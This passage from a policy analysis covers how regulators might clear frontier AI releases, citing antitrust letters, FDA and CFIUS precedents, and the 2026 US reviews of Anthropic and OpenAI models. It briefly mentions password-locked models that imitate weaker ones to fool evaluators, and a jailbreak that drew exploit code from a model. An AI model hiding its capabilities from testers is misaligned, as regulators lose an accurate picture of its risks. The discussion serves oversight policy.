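If the developers began by sharing details of attacks and later discussed when to release the next model, the letter would not cover those later discussions, just as ISS's letter did not cover consulting. Safety work can easily extend to such topics, because a developer that lets a rival test an unreleased model also reveals roughly how capable the model is and how soon it might launch.

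A joint pause raises a further difficulty. One of the Chamber's contributors doubted that the agencies are allowed to weigh safety benefits against harm to competition, citing the Supreme Court's 1978 decision in National Society of Professional Engineers. The Court rejected the engineers' argument that a ban on competitive bidding was justified because low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Division would therefore find it easiest to approve incident sharing, which is probably legal already, and hardest to approve a pause, for which developers most need an assurance.

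For some projects, an existing statute may offer more protection than a letter. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, companies that notify the government of a joint research venture can limit any damages to the plaintiff's actual losses. Courts must also judge the venture under the rule of reason, including in cases under similar state laws. Felstead thinks joint testing would probably qualify. The act excludes agreements that restrict the marketing or distribution of a product, so it would not cover a pause unless Congress amended it.

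### How far the tax explanation carries over

Givati's strongest argument is much weaker for frontier developers. A taxpayer that keeps quiet will probably escape an audit, but the leading AI companies are unlikely to go unnoticed. In April 2026 the Antitrust Division's acting head, Omeed Assefi, said his team wanted to be sure companies "aren't running afoul of information-sharing and collaboration", according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026). Lehane himself told reporters about the three-company talks. A request would not alert the Division to these talks, but it would give the Division documents it might otherwise have to demand.

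The point about expertise hardly applies, because the Antitrust Division both writes the letters and brings the cases. Publication matters more, because if the Division approved one group's pause, other industries could cite the letter to justify limiting output in the name of safety. Several of the Chamber's contributors distrust such arguments, and one pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards using safety as a pretext.

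Developers might also gain by acting first, as taxpayers do. Morrison Foerster notes that the Division is short of staff, and it might not want to assign lawyers to a case against companies that had shared warnings about dangerous models. But private plaintiffs would not share that reluctance and could still sue a developer that relied on it. Taxpayers don't face this risk, since their customers cannot sue them for underpaying tax.

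A developer's threat to do something else if it is refused has more force in AI than in tax. If the Division refused to approve the exchange of attack details, the developer could keep them to itself, and its rivals might release models with the same flaw. A government that wants to prevent this has a reason to approve the exchange. It has much less reason to approve a pause if it wants American companies to move quickly.

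### Whether any laboratory has asked

By December 2026 there was no public report that a frontier developer had requested a business review letter about AI safety. Felstead wrote in November 2025 that no laboratory had requested one. He suggested that laboratories feared the Division would decline to state its intentions, leaving them with more uncertainty and the prospect of an investigation.

A simpler reason at the time was that the programme had been inactive since 2021, so a laboratory that asked in 2025 had little prospect of an answer. The silence before 8 July 2026, when the Division invited requests again, is therefore weak evidence of what developers thought of the letters. The silence since then is more informative but covers only five months. A request sent in September could easily still be waiting for a reply, and the Division might not have published it yet.

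Firms requested few letters even in ordinary years. The Division issued more than 150 between 1991 and 2021, or about five a year for the whole economy, and it received fewer than five requests a year from 2009 to 2019. A handful of AI companies would probably not request many.

Developers also have reasons to wait for new guidance or legislation instead. The Justice Department's *Agencies Launch Joint Public Inquiry* had already announced a joint inquiry with the FTC into new guidance on cooperation between competitors. The agencies had withdrawn the previous guidelines in December 2024. Guidance would help every developer without requiring any to hand over its plans, and Felstead calls a business review the "more onerous" option. In Congress, Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed a narrow exemption for sharing information about cyber and biological threats, loss of control over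 AI systems, and Chinese attempts to extract data. Bloomberg's source said the proposal had become part of the annual defence bill. Unlike a letter from the Division, a statutory exemption would bind the courts.

Changes at the top of the Division are another reason for caution. Assefi was its acting head in April, President Trump nominated Adam Candeub in July to lead it, and Woodward was running it by September. A developer that received a letter from one head could not be sure that the next would agree with it.

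The Division could at least shorten the wait. It has set up expedited procedures for companies responding to hurricanes and COVID-19, and it issued nine letters in 2020. A similar procedure for AI incidents would reduce the cost of delay, which is the part of the calculation the Division controls. If the procedure cut that cost from $6 million to $3 million in the invented example, even a letter that bound only one agency would be worth requesting, provided an unfavourable answer did no further damage.

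## Conditional clearances: conditions, revocation and what firms reveal

A conditional clearance, unlike an opinion letter, permits a release, but only within limits. The export limits on Fable 5 and the restricted release of GPT-5.6 in 2026 each left the developer with an option between a full launch and none. Such options matter for disclosure because a company has good reason to hide a flaw if it expects that admitting it will lead to a refusal.

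### What a clearance contains

The company in the earlier example has a model with strong hacking skills and weak safeguards four weeks before launch. An agency with the power to hold back the release might offer the company terms like these, which are invented.

| Part of the clearance | Terms in this case |
|---|---|
| Evidence | Test results with and without the safeguards, and every known way around them |
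| Permitted users | 200 security companies that the developer has vetted |
| Functions switched off | Writing working code to exploit a flaw |
| Monitoring | The developer keeps logs of attempts to get past the safeguards |
| Reports | A monthly summary, and notice within 72 hours if an attempt succeeds |
| Trigger for widening access | 60 days without a success, and a clean repeat test |
| Trigger for tightening it | One success |
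| Trigger for revocation | False evidence, or serious harm that tighter limits could not prevent |

The other terms depend on the evidence. If the company leaves out one way around the safeguards, the agency might set its limits for the wrong danger. Monitoring can correct some of these mistakes, because users will try things the testers did not think of.

The company can use the revocation triggers to judge how its own reports are likely to affect its clearance. If the agency could revoke the clearance at any time and for any reason, the company would have to guess, and its lawyers would probably assume that reporting a problem would lead to revocation.

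These terms also depend on the developer still controlling the model. A company that runs the model on its own computers can cut off a customer in minutes. But if it has published the model's weights, the numbers needed to run it, revoking the clearance cannot retrieve copies that others have already downloaded.

### When revealing a flaw is cheaper than hiding it

Suppose, again with invented figures, that the company can either reveal the flaw or hide it. If it hides the flaw, there is a 30% chance that someone discovers it and the company loses $200 million, so hiding costs $60 million on average. If the agency can only approve or refuse a release, revealing the flaw leads to a refusal that costs $100 million, so the company hides the flaw and launches without restrictions. If the agency can also offer a restricted launch that costs the company only $40 million, the company reveals the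 flaw.

After the launch, the same company may stay silent about a flaw for fear of losing its clearance. Suppose it finds a second flaw, and staying silent would again cost it $60 million on average. The company will stay silent if a report would lead the agency to revoke the clearance, at a cost of $80 million, but will report the flaw if the agency would only switch off one function until the company had repaired it, at a cost of $30 million.

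| Stage | Agency's response to bad news | Cost of revealing | Expected cost of hiding | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before launch | Refusal | $100m | $60m | Hide |
| Before launch | Restricted launch | $40m | $60m | Reveal |
| After launch | Revocation | $80m | $60m | Hide |
| After launch | One function off until repaired | $30m | $60m | Reveal |

The agency does not have to rule out refusal or revocation for the company to disclose the flaw. The company will reveal it before launch if it thinks the chance of refusal is below one in three, and will report it after launch if it thinks the chance of revocation is below 60%. But the company has to trust the agency, which may be tempted to revoke the clearance once it has the report, especially if the flaw is in the news. Written triggers for revocation make it harder for the agency to go back on its word.

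Some flaws are so dangerous that the agency should revoke the clearance, and the company will know it. Better detection can lead the company to report these flaws even though a promise of mild treatment cannot. If the chance of discovery rose from 30% to 45%, silence would have an expected cost of $90 million, and the company would report even if it were certain to lose its clearance.

Mild conditions can also weaken the company's incentive to fix a flaw. Suppose it could repair the first flaw before launch for $50 million. If the agency would otherwise refuse clearance, the company would pay for the repair, because hiding the flaw would cost more. If it could instead accept a restricted launch at a cost of $40 million, it would leave the flaw unrepaired. The agency can restore some of the incentive by promising wider access after a repair.

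Other authorities complicate the decision because they can often see a restriction. A state attorney general who sees that the model no longer writes exploit code can guess that somebody found a problem. Revealing the first flaw saves the company $20 million, but the company would go back to hiding it if revealing it raised the expected penalties from other authorities by more than that.

### Approval, withdrawal and liability

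An agency also has to decide how much proof to demand before launch and how readily to withdraw a product afterwards. In *Regulation with Experimentation*, Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani (2022) model this choice for a product that is either good or bad for society, and nobody knows which at first. The firm pays for tests, and each result raises or lowers the estimated chance that the product is good. After launch, use of the product provides more evidence.

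An ideal planner would use three cut-offs for the chance that a product is good. For example, with invented figures, the planner might abandon the product if that chance falls to 20% during testing, launch it if the chance reaches 80%, and withdraw it if the chance later falls to 40%. The withdrawal cut-off is higher than the abandonment cut-off because, in the model, testing costs only money, while a bad product on the market harms people. The firm earns the same from a good product as from a bad one, so without regulation it would launch at once and never withdraw.

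Henry and colleagues compare three ways to change this. Under liability, the firm pays for each period that a bad product stays on the market. Under withdrawal regulation, an agency orders the product off the market once the evidence is bad enough. Under authorisation, the firm also needs approval before launch. In all three cases, the firm decides how long to keep testing.

If a firm collects the whole benefit of a good product, making it pay for all the harm from a bad one is enough to produce the ideal result. But many firms collect only part of the benefit. A vaccine maker, for example, isn't paid for protecting people who never bought the vaccine. Full liability would make such a firm give up on testing too early. Withdrawal regulation discourages testing less than liability does, even if the product would leave the market at the same point, because the firm does not have to pay for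 the harm done before withdrawal.

| Benefit to others that the firm cannot collect | Best combination in the model |
|---|---|
| None | Full liability is enough |
| Small | Approval and withdrawal at the ideal cut-offs, plus partial liability |
| Large | Easier approval and slower withdrawal than the ideal, with no liability |

In the last case, the firm has too little reason to keep testing, so the agency has to make success more rewarding. If the benefit to others is small, a firm that might win an agency's approval tends to keep testing a doubtful product for too long, and liability discourages this.

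Henry and colleagues find a roughly similar pattern in practice. Makers of ordinary consumer products face little regulation and significant liability. Aircraft makers face significant regulation as well as liability, while drug makers go through long trials but seldom pay damages unless they withheld information. Merck, for example, faced large damages over its painkiller Vioxx after failing to report some evidence of harm. Such liability penalizes concealment while adding little to what firms lose by reporting bad news honestly.

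The US Supreme Court has ruled both ways on whether regulatory approval protects a company from lawsuits. In Riegel v. Medtronic (2008), it held by eight votes to one that federal approval protected the maker of a medical device from claims under state law. A year later, in Wyeth v. Levine, it held by six to three that approval of a drug's label did not protect the manufacturer. Supporters of protection argued that lawsuits would discourage innovation, while opponents argued that the threat of lawsuits made companies disclose dangers sooner. Henry and colleagues would grant protection only where the benefit to others is large.

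Henry and colleagues' model could support lenient approval and no liability for frontier AI if the technology is expected to bring large benefits to people who never pay for it. But the model assumes that all test results are public, which is reasonable for drug trials because companies have to disclose them. An AI developer can keep a bad result to itself, and exempting it from liability would also give it less to lose by doing so.

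The model also fits harm that builds up while a product is on sale better than it fits a single disaster. Henry and colleagues note that after a one-off accident, liability would not lead a firm to withdraw its product, because the damage would already be done. The agency would have to order the withdrawal. Even that order would come too late if thieves had already copied a dangerous AI system.

### Drugs approved before the final trial

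Since 1992, the US FDA has granted a form of conditional clearance called accelerated approval. It lets a company sell a drug for a serious disease on early evidence, such as a shrinking tumour, on condition that the company then runs a trial to confirm that patients benefit. If the trial fails, the FDA can withdraw the approval.

The FDA had granted 278 accelerated approvals by the end of 2021, and 104 still had incomplete confirmatory trials, according to *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, a report by the health department's inspector general. For 35 of the 104, at least one trial had missed its original completion date. Four had trials between five and nearly 12 years late. Companies or the FDA had withdrawn 13% of the 278 approvals.

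The figure of 35 out of 104 probably makes the record look better than it was. It leaves out trials that finished late, and some of the 104 drugs had trials that were not yet due. Another group of researchers counted only trials finished or due by September 2021 and found that 54 out of 100 were late, according to HCPLive. By then companies had finished 27 of the late trials, typically a year after the deadline. Another 24 were still incomplete and typically 1.8 years overdue.

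A company can benefit from finishing a drug trial late. Suppose, with invented figures, that a drug earns $50 million a year and has a 40% chance of failing its trial and leaving the market. Delaying the result by a year is worth $20 million to the company on average (40% of $50 million), because a drug that would have failed stays on sale for another year. Public programmes pay the full price until the trial is finished. According to AJMC (2025), Medicare and Medicaid spent more than $18 billion between 2018 and 2021 on drugs with overdue trials.

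Companies may not have delayed on purpose. The inspector general found that common causes included changes in the standard treatment for a disease and sales of the drug to another company, according to BioPharma Dive. A trial that compares a new drug with an outdated treatment may no longer be worth finishing. ConsultantLive reported that 93% of trials for uses other than cancer were late, compared with 46% of cancer trials, although the first group included only about 16 trials. The researchers could not identify the reasons for the delays.

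The FDA was also slow to insist that companies finish the studies it required. NPR's *Drugmakers are slow to prove medicines that got a fast track* identified 33 studies, about a quarter of those still required, that companies expected to finish at least a year after the FDA's deadline. Another 28% did not appear in the public register of trials, which suggests that they had not begun. The inspector general later reported that the FDA "faces challenges in withdrawing approval" when a trial fails to confirm a benefit, according to Pharmacy Times (2025).

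At the end of 2022, Congress gave the FDA more power to make sure that a confirmatory trial is under way before it approves a drug, and required companies to report on their progress every six months, according to RAPS, an association of regulatory specialists. The FDA can therefore use its strongest power, refusal, while the company still needs its approval. Regular reports should also make it harder for a company to fall years behind without anyone noticing. We can't tell from figures that end in 2021 whether the change has worked.

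Late evidence would be a worse problem for AI, because a frontier model may have a successor within months. If an agency cleared a model on condition that the developer tested for a particular danger within a year, the result could arrive after most customers had moved on. The developer would then have little to lose from revocation, and the public would have used the model throughout its commercial life without the test result.

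### Foreign buyers who file early

American review of foreign investment gives companies a more valuable reward for coming forward. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) examines foreign purchases of American businesses for national security risks. The Treasury chairs it, and its members include the Commerce, Defense and Justice Departments. Most buyers can choose whether to file, but a 2018 law requires filing for some deals, including certain investments in critical technology.

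A buyer that files can get clearance within months, and with it a safe harbour, meaning the committee normally cannot reopen the deal. A buyer that does not file has no such protection and can face a challenge years later. The Chinese company Beijing Kunlun bought control of the dating app Grindr in 2016 without filing. The committee later objected, and Kunlun agreed in 2019 to sell.

The buyer can send a short declaration, which the committee assesses in 30 days, or a full notice, which leads to a 45-day review. If the committee still has concerns after that review, it opens an investigation that normally lasts up to another 45 days. The drawback of a declaration is that the committee can reply that it cannot decide from the declaration alone. The buyer then has no safe harbour and has already told the government about the deal.

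The committee can also clear a deal on conditions, for example by limiting who may see sensitive data. It can reopen the case if a company gave it false information or left out something important. If a company seriously breaks its conditions, the committee can reopen the case only after finding that no other remedy is adequate. T-Mobile breached conditions attached to its merger with Sprint by failing to prevent unauthorised access to sensitive data and failing to report some incidents promptly. The committee left the merger in place and announced in 2024 that T-Mobile had paid a $60 million penalty.

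The drawback of promising not to look again is that the agency may learn more later. *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control* (Ottaviani and Wickelgren, 2024) examines when a regulator should make such a promise. In the model, new information arrives only after the company has acted, and undoing the action then is expensive.

Both conditions apply to a merger, since it is hard to separate two companies after years together. It is easier to withdraw a model that the developer hosts, although customers may have built products on it. A model's dangers may also change after clearance as users find ways to get more out of it. The case for a permanent safe harbour is therefore weaker for a model than for a merger, and a promise covering a few months or a named group of users would be easier to justify.

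Under the committee's safe harbour, a single filing produces an answer that several national security agencies have to respect, a feature frontier developers would value. The safe harbour covers only the committee's own power over the deal, so the Justice Department can still challenge the merger under antitrust law, and the Commerce Department can still require an export licence for the company's technology.

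### An early proposal for certifying frontier models

*Certified Safe* (August 2024) sets out in detail how the government could require approval for frontier AI models. It borrows mainly from how the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new aircraft. Developers would need approval from a new agency, the Federal AI Administration, both to train a model and to release it. The rules would apply to any model its developer planned to train with more than 10²⁶ calculations, a threshold taken from a Biden administration order that President Trump has since revoked.

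Before training, the developer would have to predict how capable the model would be at several stages. *Certified Safe* argues that the developer would have a reason to predict honestly. An overestimate would make it pay for safety measures it did not need, and an underestimate might lead the agency to pause the training or examine the model more closely.

During training, the developer and the agency would agree on a list of safety requirements and a test for each. A board of officials and independent experts would then be given full access to the model to check the results. It would repeat a sample of the tests, preferably without telling the developer in advance which ones.

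A developer that could not meet a requirement could change the model or ask for a more limited release. Changing the model would mean repeating many of the tests, so a limited release might be more attractive. This resembles the restricted launch in the invented example, where a developer with a bad result loses only part of its market.

Successful applicants would receive a "model deployment card" listing the permitted uses, and any other release would be illegal. The card could also require outside monitoring and a procedure for shutting the model down in an emergency. After launch, the developer would have to repeat tests as new methods appeared, report incidents and near misses, and admit inspectors. The agency could fine the developer or suspend or revoke its certificate. Because the same agency would receive near-miss reports and could withdraw the model, developers would need to know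 that it would not do so after every report.

### Evasion and delay

*Certified Safe* grades 12 obstacles to its plan and calls five of them "deep", meaning that the plan cannot succeed without much more work on them. One is the release of a model that the agency has not certified. A developer might obtain a certificate for one model and secretly sell another, or let its own engineers use a model before the agency approved it. The developer might also show the agency a disguised version of the model. Researchers have trained models to imitate a weaker model unless the user enters a password.

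Volkswagen similarly installed devices in 11 million vehicles that reduced emissions during laboratory tests but not in normal driving. Regulators found out in August 2015, when an employee told them against his supervisors' instructions. *Certified Safe* therefore recommends protecting and rewarding whistleblowers. It treats secret training as a lesser concern, because a frontier model needs an enormous data centre that is hard to hide.

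Reputation should also discourage cheating. Drug companies make much of their money from their newest products, so they need the FDA to trust them when they apply again. Frontier models go out of date even faster than drugs. *Certified Safe* suggests Boeing was willing to mislead the FAA about its 737 MAX partly because an aircraft maker depends less on a steady flow of new approvals. By the same reasoning, a developer would be most tempted to cheat if it thought a single model would put it permanently ahead of its rivals.

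The cost and delay of regulation are another serious obstacle. The plan's main purpose is to get more proof of safety than developers would gather on their own, and any agency that demands this will slow them down. The fear is that the United States would lose its lead over China as a result. *Certified Safe* cites nuclear power as an industry where approval rules held back innovation. To save time, it suggests that developers submit each result as soon as it is ready and that the agency publish standard tests for common requirements.

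The delay would also discourage disclosure. If the restricted launch in the invented example required more tests that cost the developer another $25 million, revealing the flaw would cost $65 million. That is more than the $60 million expected cost of hiding it, so the developer would stay silent. Quick decisions on limited releases may therefore encourage disclosure as much as mild conditions do.

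The threshold for regulation would need frequent changes too. *Certified Safe* cites a forecast that training a model as capable as one at the threshold, which cost more than $150 million in 2024, would cost only $1 million by 2028. If the agency kept the threshold at 10²⁶ calculations, some dangerous models would escape review. If it lowered the threshold, it would have to handle many more developers, and each would probably wait longer for a decision.

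*Certified Safe* argues that approval would have to be federal, because separate state systems would be unlikely to work. But federal approval would not necessarily protect a developer from state lawsuits. Drug makers still faced them after Wyeth v. Levine, and certified AI developers might too unless Congress expressly barred such suits.

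## The United States federal review of frontier models in 2026

In 2026 the US government influenced frontier model releases through a voluntary review, requests to individual companies and, on one occasion, export controls. No federal agency issues the kind of certificate that *Certified Safe* proposed.

### The text of Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026. An earlier draft had proposed 90 days of mandatory testing, according to The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order*, but officials settled on a milder version after weeks of argument.

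The final text appears in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 3 gives the Treasury Secretary, the NSA director and the CISA director 60 days to build the review. They must develop a classified way to measure models' cyber capabilities, and a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA director decides which models are covered after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, CISA and, where appropriate, others in the Department of War (the administration's name for the Pentagon). The Commerce Secretary, who controls both CAISI and the export control office, has a consulting role in the review as a whole but is not listed among those consulted on which models are covered.

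Under the framework these officials design, a developer can ask whether a model it is still building counts as covered. It can also give the government access to the model for up to 30 days and work with the government to choose "trusted partners" who get the model early.

The order places the 30 days for government review before the developer gives the model to its trusted partners, although news reports usually describe them as coming before the public release. A company that followed the text would therefore go through a government review, then a limited preview, then a general launch. The order sets no maximum length for the preview. If the review took the full 30 days and the preview lasted 13 days, as the preview of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 did, the public would wait 43 days.

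A drawback of asking whether a model is covered is that it alerts officials to something they might not have noticed, as asking the IRS for a tax ruling does. The answer creates no legal duty, but if it is "yes", the developer has disclosed to several national security offices that a model with advanced hacking skills is coming.

### What a developer can rely on

Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 authorises a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The clause limits only section 3, so it does not stop an agency from requiring a licence under another law.

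Under Section 5(a), nothing in the order affects the authority that the law gives to any department or agency. Even after the NSA has examined a company's model and found it acceptable, the export control office can still require licences, the FTC can sue over deceptive claims, and prosecutors can bring charges.

Under section 5(c), the order creates no right that anyone can enforce in court against the government or its staff. Executive orders routinely include such a clause, but it matters more here because companies are handing over their most valuable secrets. Although the order calls for "appropriate" confidentiality, use and nondisclosure requirements, a developer could not sue under it if an official passed its test results to another agency, if the review took 60 days, or if a rival got easier treatment. A separate signed agreement might give the developer more protection, and trade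 secret laws would still apply.

These clauses do not change the second enforcer's penalty in the earlier condition for reporting to two enforcers. They also give the developer no remedy if spillover is more likely than officials had led it to expect.

Just Security, an online law and policy journal, argued that the administration could not have created mandatory licensing without an existing or new statute, and that courts would quickly have blocked any attempt to do so by order alone. On this view, the president gave up no actual power in section 3(c). The Commerce Department did have statutory authority over exports, however, and used it ten days later.

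### The directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Within five weeks of the order, and before the voluntary framework existed, federal officials had intervened in the releases of Anthropic's two newest models and OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

| Date in 2026 | Who acted | What they did | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June | Commerce Secretary | Required a licence for any foreign national's access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Binding |
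| By 25 June | Two White House offices | Asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 | None |
| 26 June | Commerce Secretary | Exempted listed users of Mythos 5 | Binding, but he could change the list at any time |
| 30 June | Commerce Secretary | Withdrew the controls on both models | Commerce could reimpose them |
| 7 July | Officials whom reports did not name | Gave OpenAI a "green light" for GPT-5.6 | None known |

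Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has strong safeguards and was available to everyone, while Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners for defensive security work.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic wrote that before the launch, US officials, the UK AI Security Institute, private testers and its own staff had spent thousands of hours in total attacking the model's safeguards. It said none of them had found a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities. Anthropic still received the directive at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June and had about 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the American law firm Spencer Fane.

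The cause was a report by Amazon researchers, who had found prompts that got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. Anthropic replied in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that all eight other models it tried, including its own much smaller Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated.

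Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that the administration also objected to Anthropic's conduct, saying that Amazon had raised concerns and Anthropic had failed to respond seriously. Both accounts could be true, since a company can be slow to deal with a flaw that turns out to be minor. It is harder to answer Anthropic's complaint that the government described the jailbreak only verbally and that the letter gave no details of the security concern.

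Lutnick's letter cited export control laws on civilian technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence, according to Bloomberg. Lawyers call this kind of order an "is informed" letter, because Commerce privately informs a company that it now needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that Commerce has often sent such letters to exporters of chips and chipmaking equipment, usually about particular customers in China. It had never sent one covering every foreign national, including those living in the United States.

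Four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, asked Lutnick for an explanation on 18 June. Their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026) from Rep. Liccardo's office, contained 12 questions. The members asked what evidence showed a risk of use by foreign military intelligence, whether Commerce had judged other developers' models by the same standard, and whether anyone had invited Anthropic to fix the problem voluntarily before the directive. The last question matters for disclosure because developers gain little from reporting a problem if officials respond with a ban before giving them a chance to fix it.

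### The terms on which access returned

Lutnick's letter of 26 June let the organisations on an attached list, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5. He wrote that Anthropic had "committed to work with the U.S. government on protocols and standards and releases", and reserved the right to change the list at any time. Four days later he withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 went back on sale on 1 July.

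According to Spencer Fane, the 30 June letter lists three commitments by Anthropic: to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and to tell the government about malicious activity. Commerce may bring back the licence requirement "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". The letter sets no criteria for doing so and does not provide for notice, a hearing or an appeal.

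Anthropic therefore effectively holds a conditional clearance. The first trigger for revocation could cover a new jailbreak, an advance by a Chinese laboratory or a change in political attitudes in Washington. Anthropic has some control over the second, although the exact commitments are not public. In the previous section's hypothetical example, a company would report a new flaw after launch if it put the chance of revocation below 60%, but Anthropic has little information on which to base such an estimate.

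Anthropic made a narrow technical fix by training a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The classifier now blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases. It also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, so the settlement inconveniences Anthropic's customers too.

CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards, and Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If so, one part of the Commerce Department thought highly of the safeguards on a product that the head of the department had forced off the market. However, Anthropic was the company under review, and strong safeguards can still have a vulnerability.

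### OpenAI's limited preview

The next intervention came before the launch. The Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to a small set of approved partners at first, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). The government had never before asked an American AI company to restrict an unreleased model. Both offices are part of the White House, and neither was among the three that the order made responsible for the review.

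OpenAI agreed and announced the preview on 26 June in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), named after the most powerful of the three models in the series. The company wrote that it had shown the government its plans and the models' capabilities before the launch, and that it was starting with a limited preview "at their request". It had also told the government which partners were taking part. News reports went further than OpenAI's wording and described these partners as approved by the government.

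The company said openly that it did not want this kind of process to become "the long-term default", because such a process kept the best tools from ordinary users and from people defending computer networks. It cooperated because it thought this was the surest way to a general release within weeks.

By OpenAI's measure, Sol did not reach the most dangerous level of cyber capability. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, it found bugs and some components of an attack but did not assemble a complete attack on its own. OpenAI said it was releasing the model in phases partly because such tests cannot capture every use. This explanation fits poorly with a public message from its chief executive, Sam Altman, who called the limited preview "bad news" and said the company had been planning an open launch.

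On 7 July an unnamed source confirmed that the administration had given OpenAI the go-ahead, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported the next day. The public release followed on 9 July. Altman described a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in the weeks before, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026).

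No known law required OpenAI to wait for the federal review. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 gets the same banhammer treatment as Anthropic's Mythos* cited an unnamed source who said the government had cautioned the company against releasing the model without approval. OpenAI has not described any threat from the government.

### A framework that only participants have seen

The White House announced on 3 August that the voluntary framework was complete, after OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft. On 4 August, officials went through the final version with a larger group of companies but did not let anyone scan or photograph it, according to Axios' *Scoop* (9 September 2026). Some of the companies the framework covers now have to rely on their memory of it.

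Most public information about the framework's contents comes from unnamed people who attended briefings. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 4 August reported that the framework applies to closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose national security risks, but defines neither term. One source paraphrased the government's approach as "you know what I mean". During the 30-day review, the models would be kept in high-security environments, with limits on which employees could use them and detailed logs of who did. Officials from several parts of the administration would take part in the review.

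The logs should make it easier to trace a stolen model. They would do less to limit spillover, because they record who used a model but do not control what an authorised official later does with the test results. Involving officials from many offices makes spillover more likely.

Officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible. This makes the results more useful, because testers examine roughly what customers will get. But learning of a serious flaw that late is worse for the developer, which has little time to fix it and may already have announced a launch date.

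Open models, whose weights anyone can download, fall outside the framework. This spares many small developers a review, but it also exempts the releases that are hardest to reverse. A company that dislikes the review therefore has a reason to publish a model's weights, although few leading developers would give away a flagship model to avoid a 30-day delay.

The order requires the government to keep the benchmark classified. Publishing the hacking tests would help attackers and let developers train their models to pass them. The framework itself is not classified, but a White House official said this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests that officials could keep the test questions secret and still publish a rough capability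 threshold.

Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that the large companies at the meeting accepted the framework, while smaller laboratories resented not being told its terms. By September a coalition from the left and the right was asking the White House to publish the framework. Stan (2026) pointed out in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that only the big companies have read the rules. Newcomers cannot prepare for a review whose terms they have not seen, although many companies with less advanced models would probably not face one.

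Foreign governments are in the same position as the newcomers. The European Union declined to comment on whether it might count as a trusted partner, and the British government did not answer, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner asked in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) whether it stops companies from sharing models with other governments. A developer that also works with the UK AI Security Institute needs to know this before it signs up.

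### GPT-6 Astra and the months that followed

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. It was the company's first model to reach the "critical" level of cyber capability under OpenAI's own safety policy, meaning it can potentially find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance.

The launch of GPT-6 Astra was much like the one in June. OpenAI had slowed it down to add safety tests, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). This time, the company added the tests because of its own assessment of the model. A limited set of organisations got the model first, and paying ChatGPT customers were to get it within days. Only a small group of trusted testers had access to its strongest hacking abilities.

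Public accounts of the launch do not make clear whether the government spent up to 30 days with Astra, or whether the NSA designated it as covered. The review may have worked quietly and well, or Astra, the first model that OpenAI rated critical, may never have gone through it. Outsiders cannot tell which happened while the framework and its results stay secret.

Anthropic's standing with the government varied by department. On 2 September, Lutnick, whose department had once pulled Mythos from the market, was asked whether he trusted the company's chief executive. He replied "We trust Anthropic" and "They've done what we asked", Axios' *Lutnick* (2026) reported. The Pentagon affirmed its ban on Mythos the next day, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026). The NSA is part of the Pentagon, so the official who decides whether Anthropic's next model is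 covered works for the department that still bans Mythos.

The most recent federal step concerned companies' internal controls. On 3 December the White House's AI task force met the six companies that had signed its accord. According to CNA, the companies agreed to announce by the end of the year how they would keep their models from getting into computer systems unexpectedly, and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. A committee of independent directors at each company should also meet by then to review the company's compliance. None of these dates depends on the release of a model, and the White House did not mention the framework in its account of the meeting.

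### A voluntary programme or licensing without rules

In the administration's view, the review is a voluntary programme that addresses a real danger. The danger is not seriously disputed, and Anthropic itself writes that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. The order explicitly states that it does not establish licensing, and its opening section criticises "overly burdensome regulation". Lutnick described the work on Fable 5 as a joint effort to "analyze and approve" the model, and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, wrote that government and industry had cooperated "in a way we have never seen before", according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026).

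Speed also counts in the administration's favour, because formal rules usually take many months to write and officials who believed a dangerous model was already on sale could not wait that long. Even Anthropic thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases. It objected because the directive did not come from a transparent, fair statutory process "grounded in technical facts".

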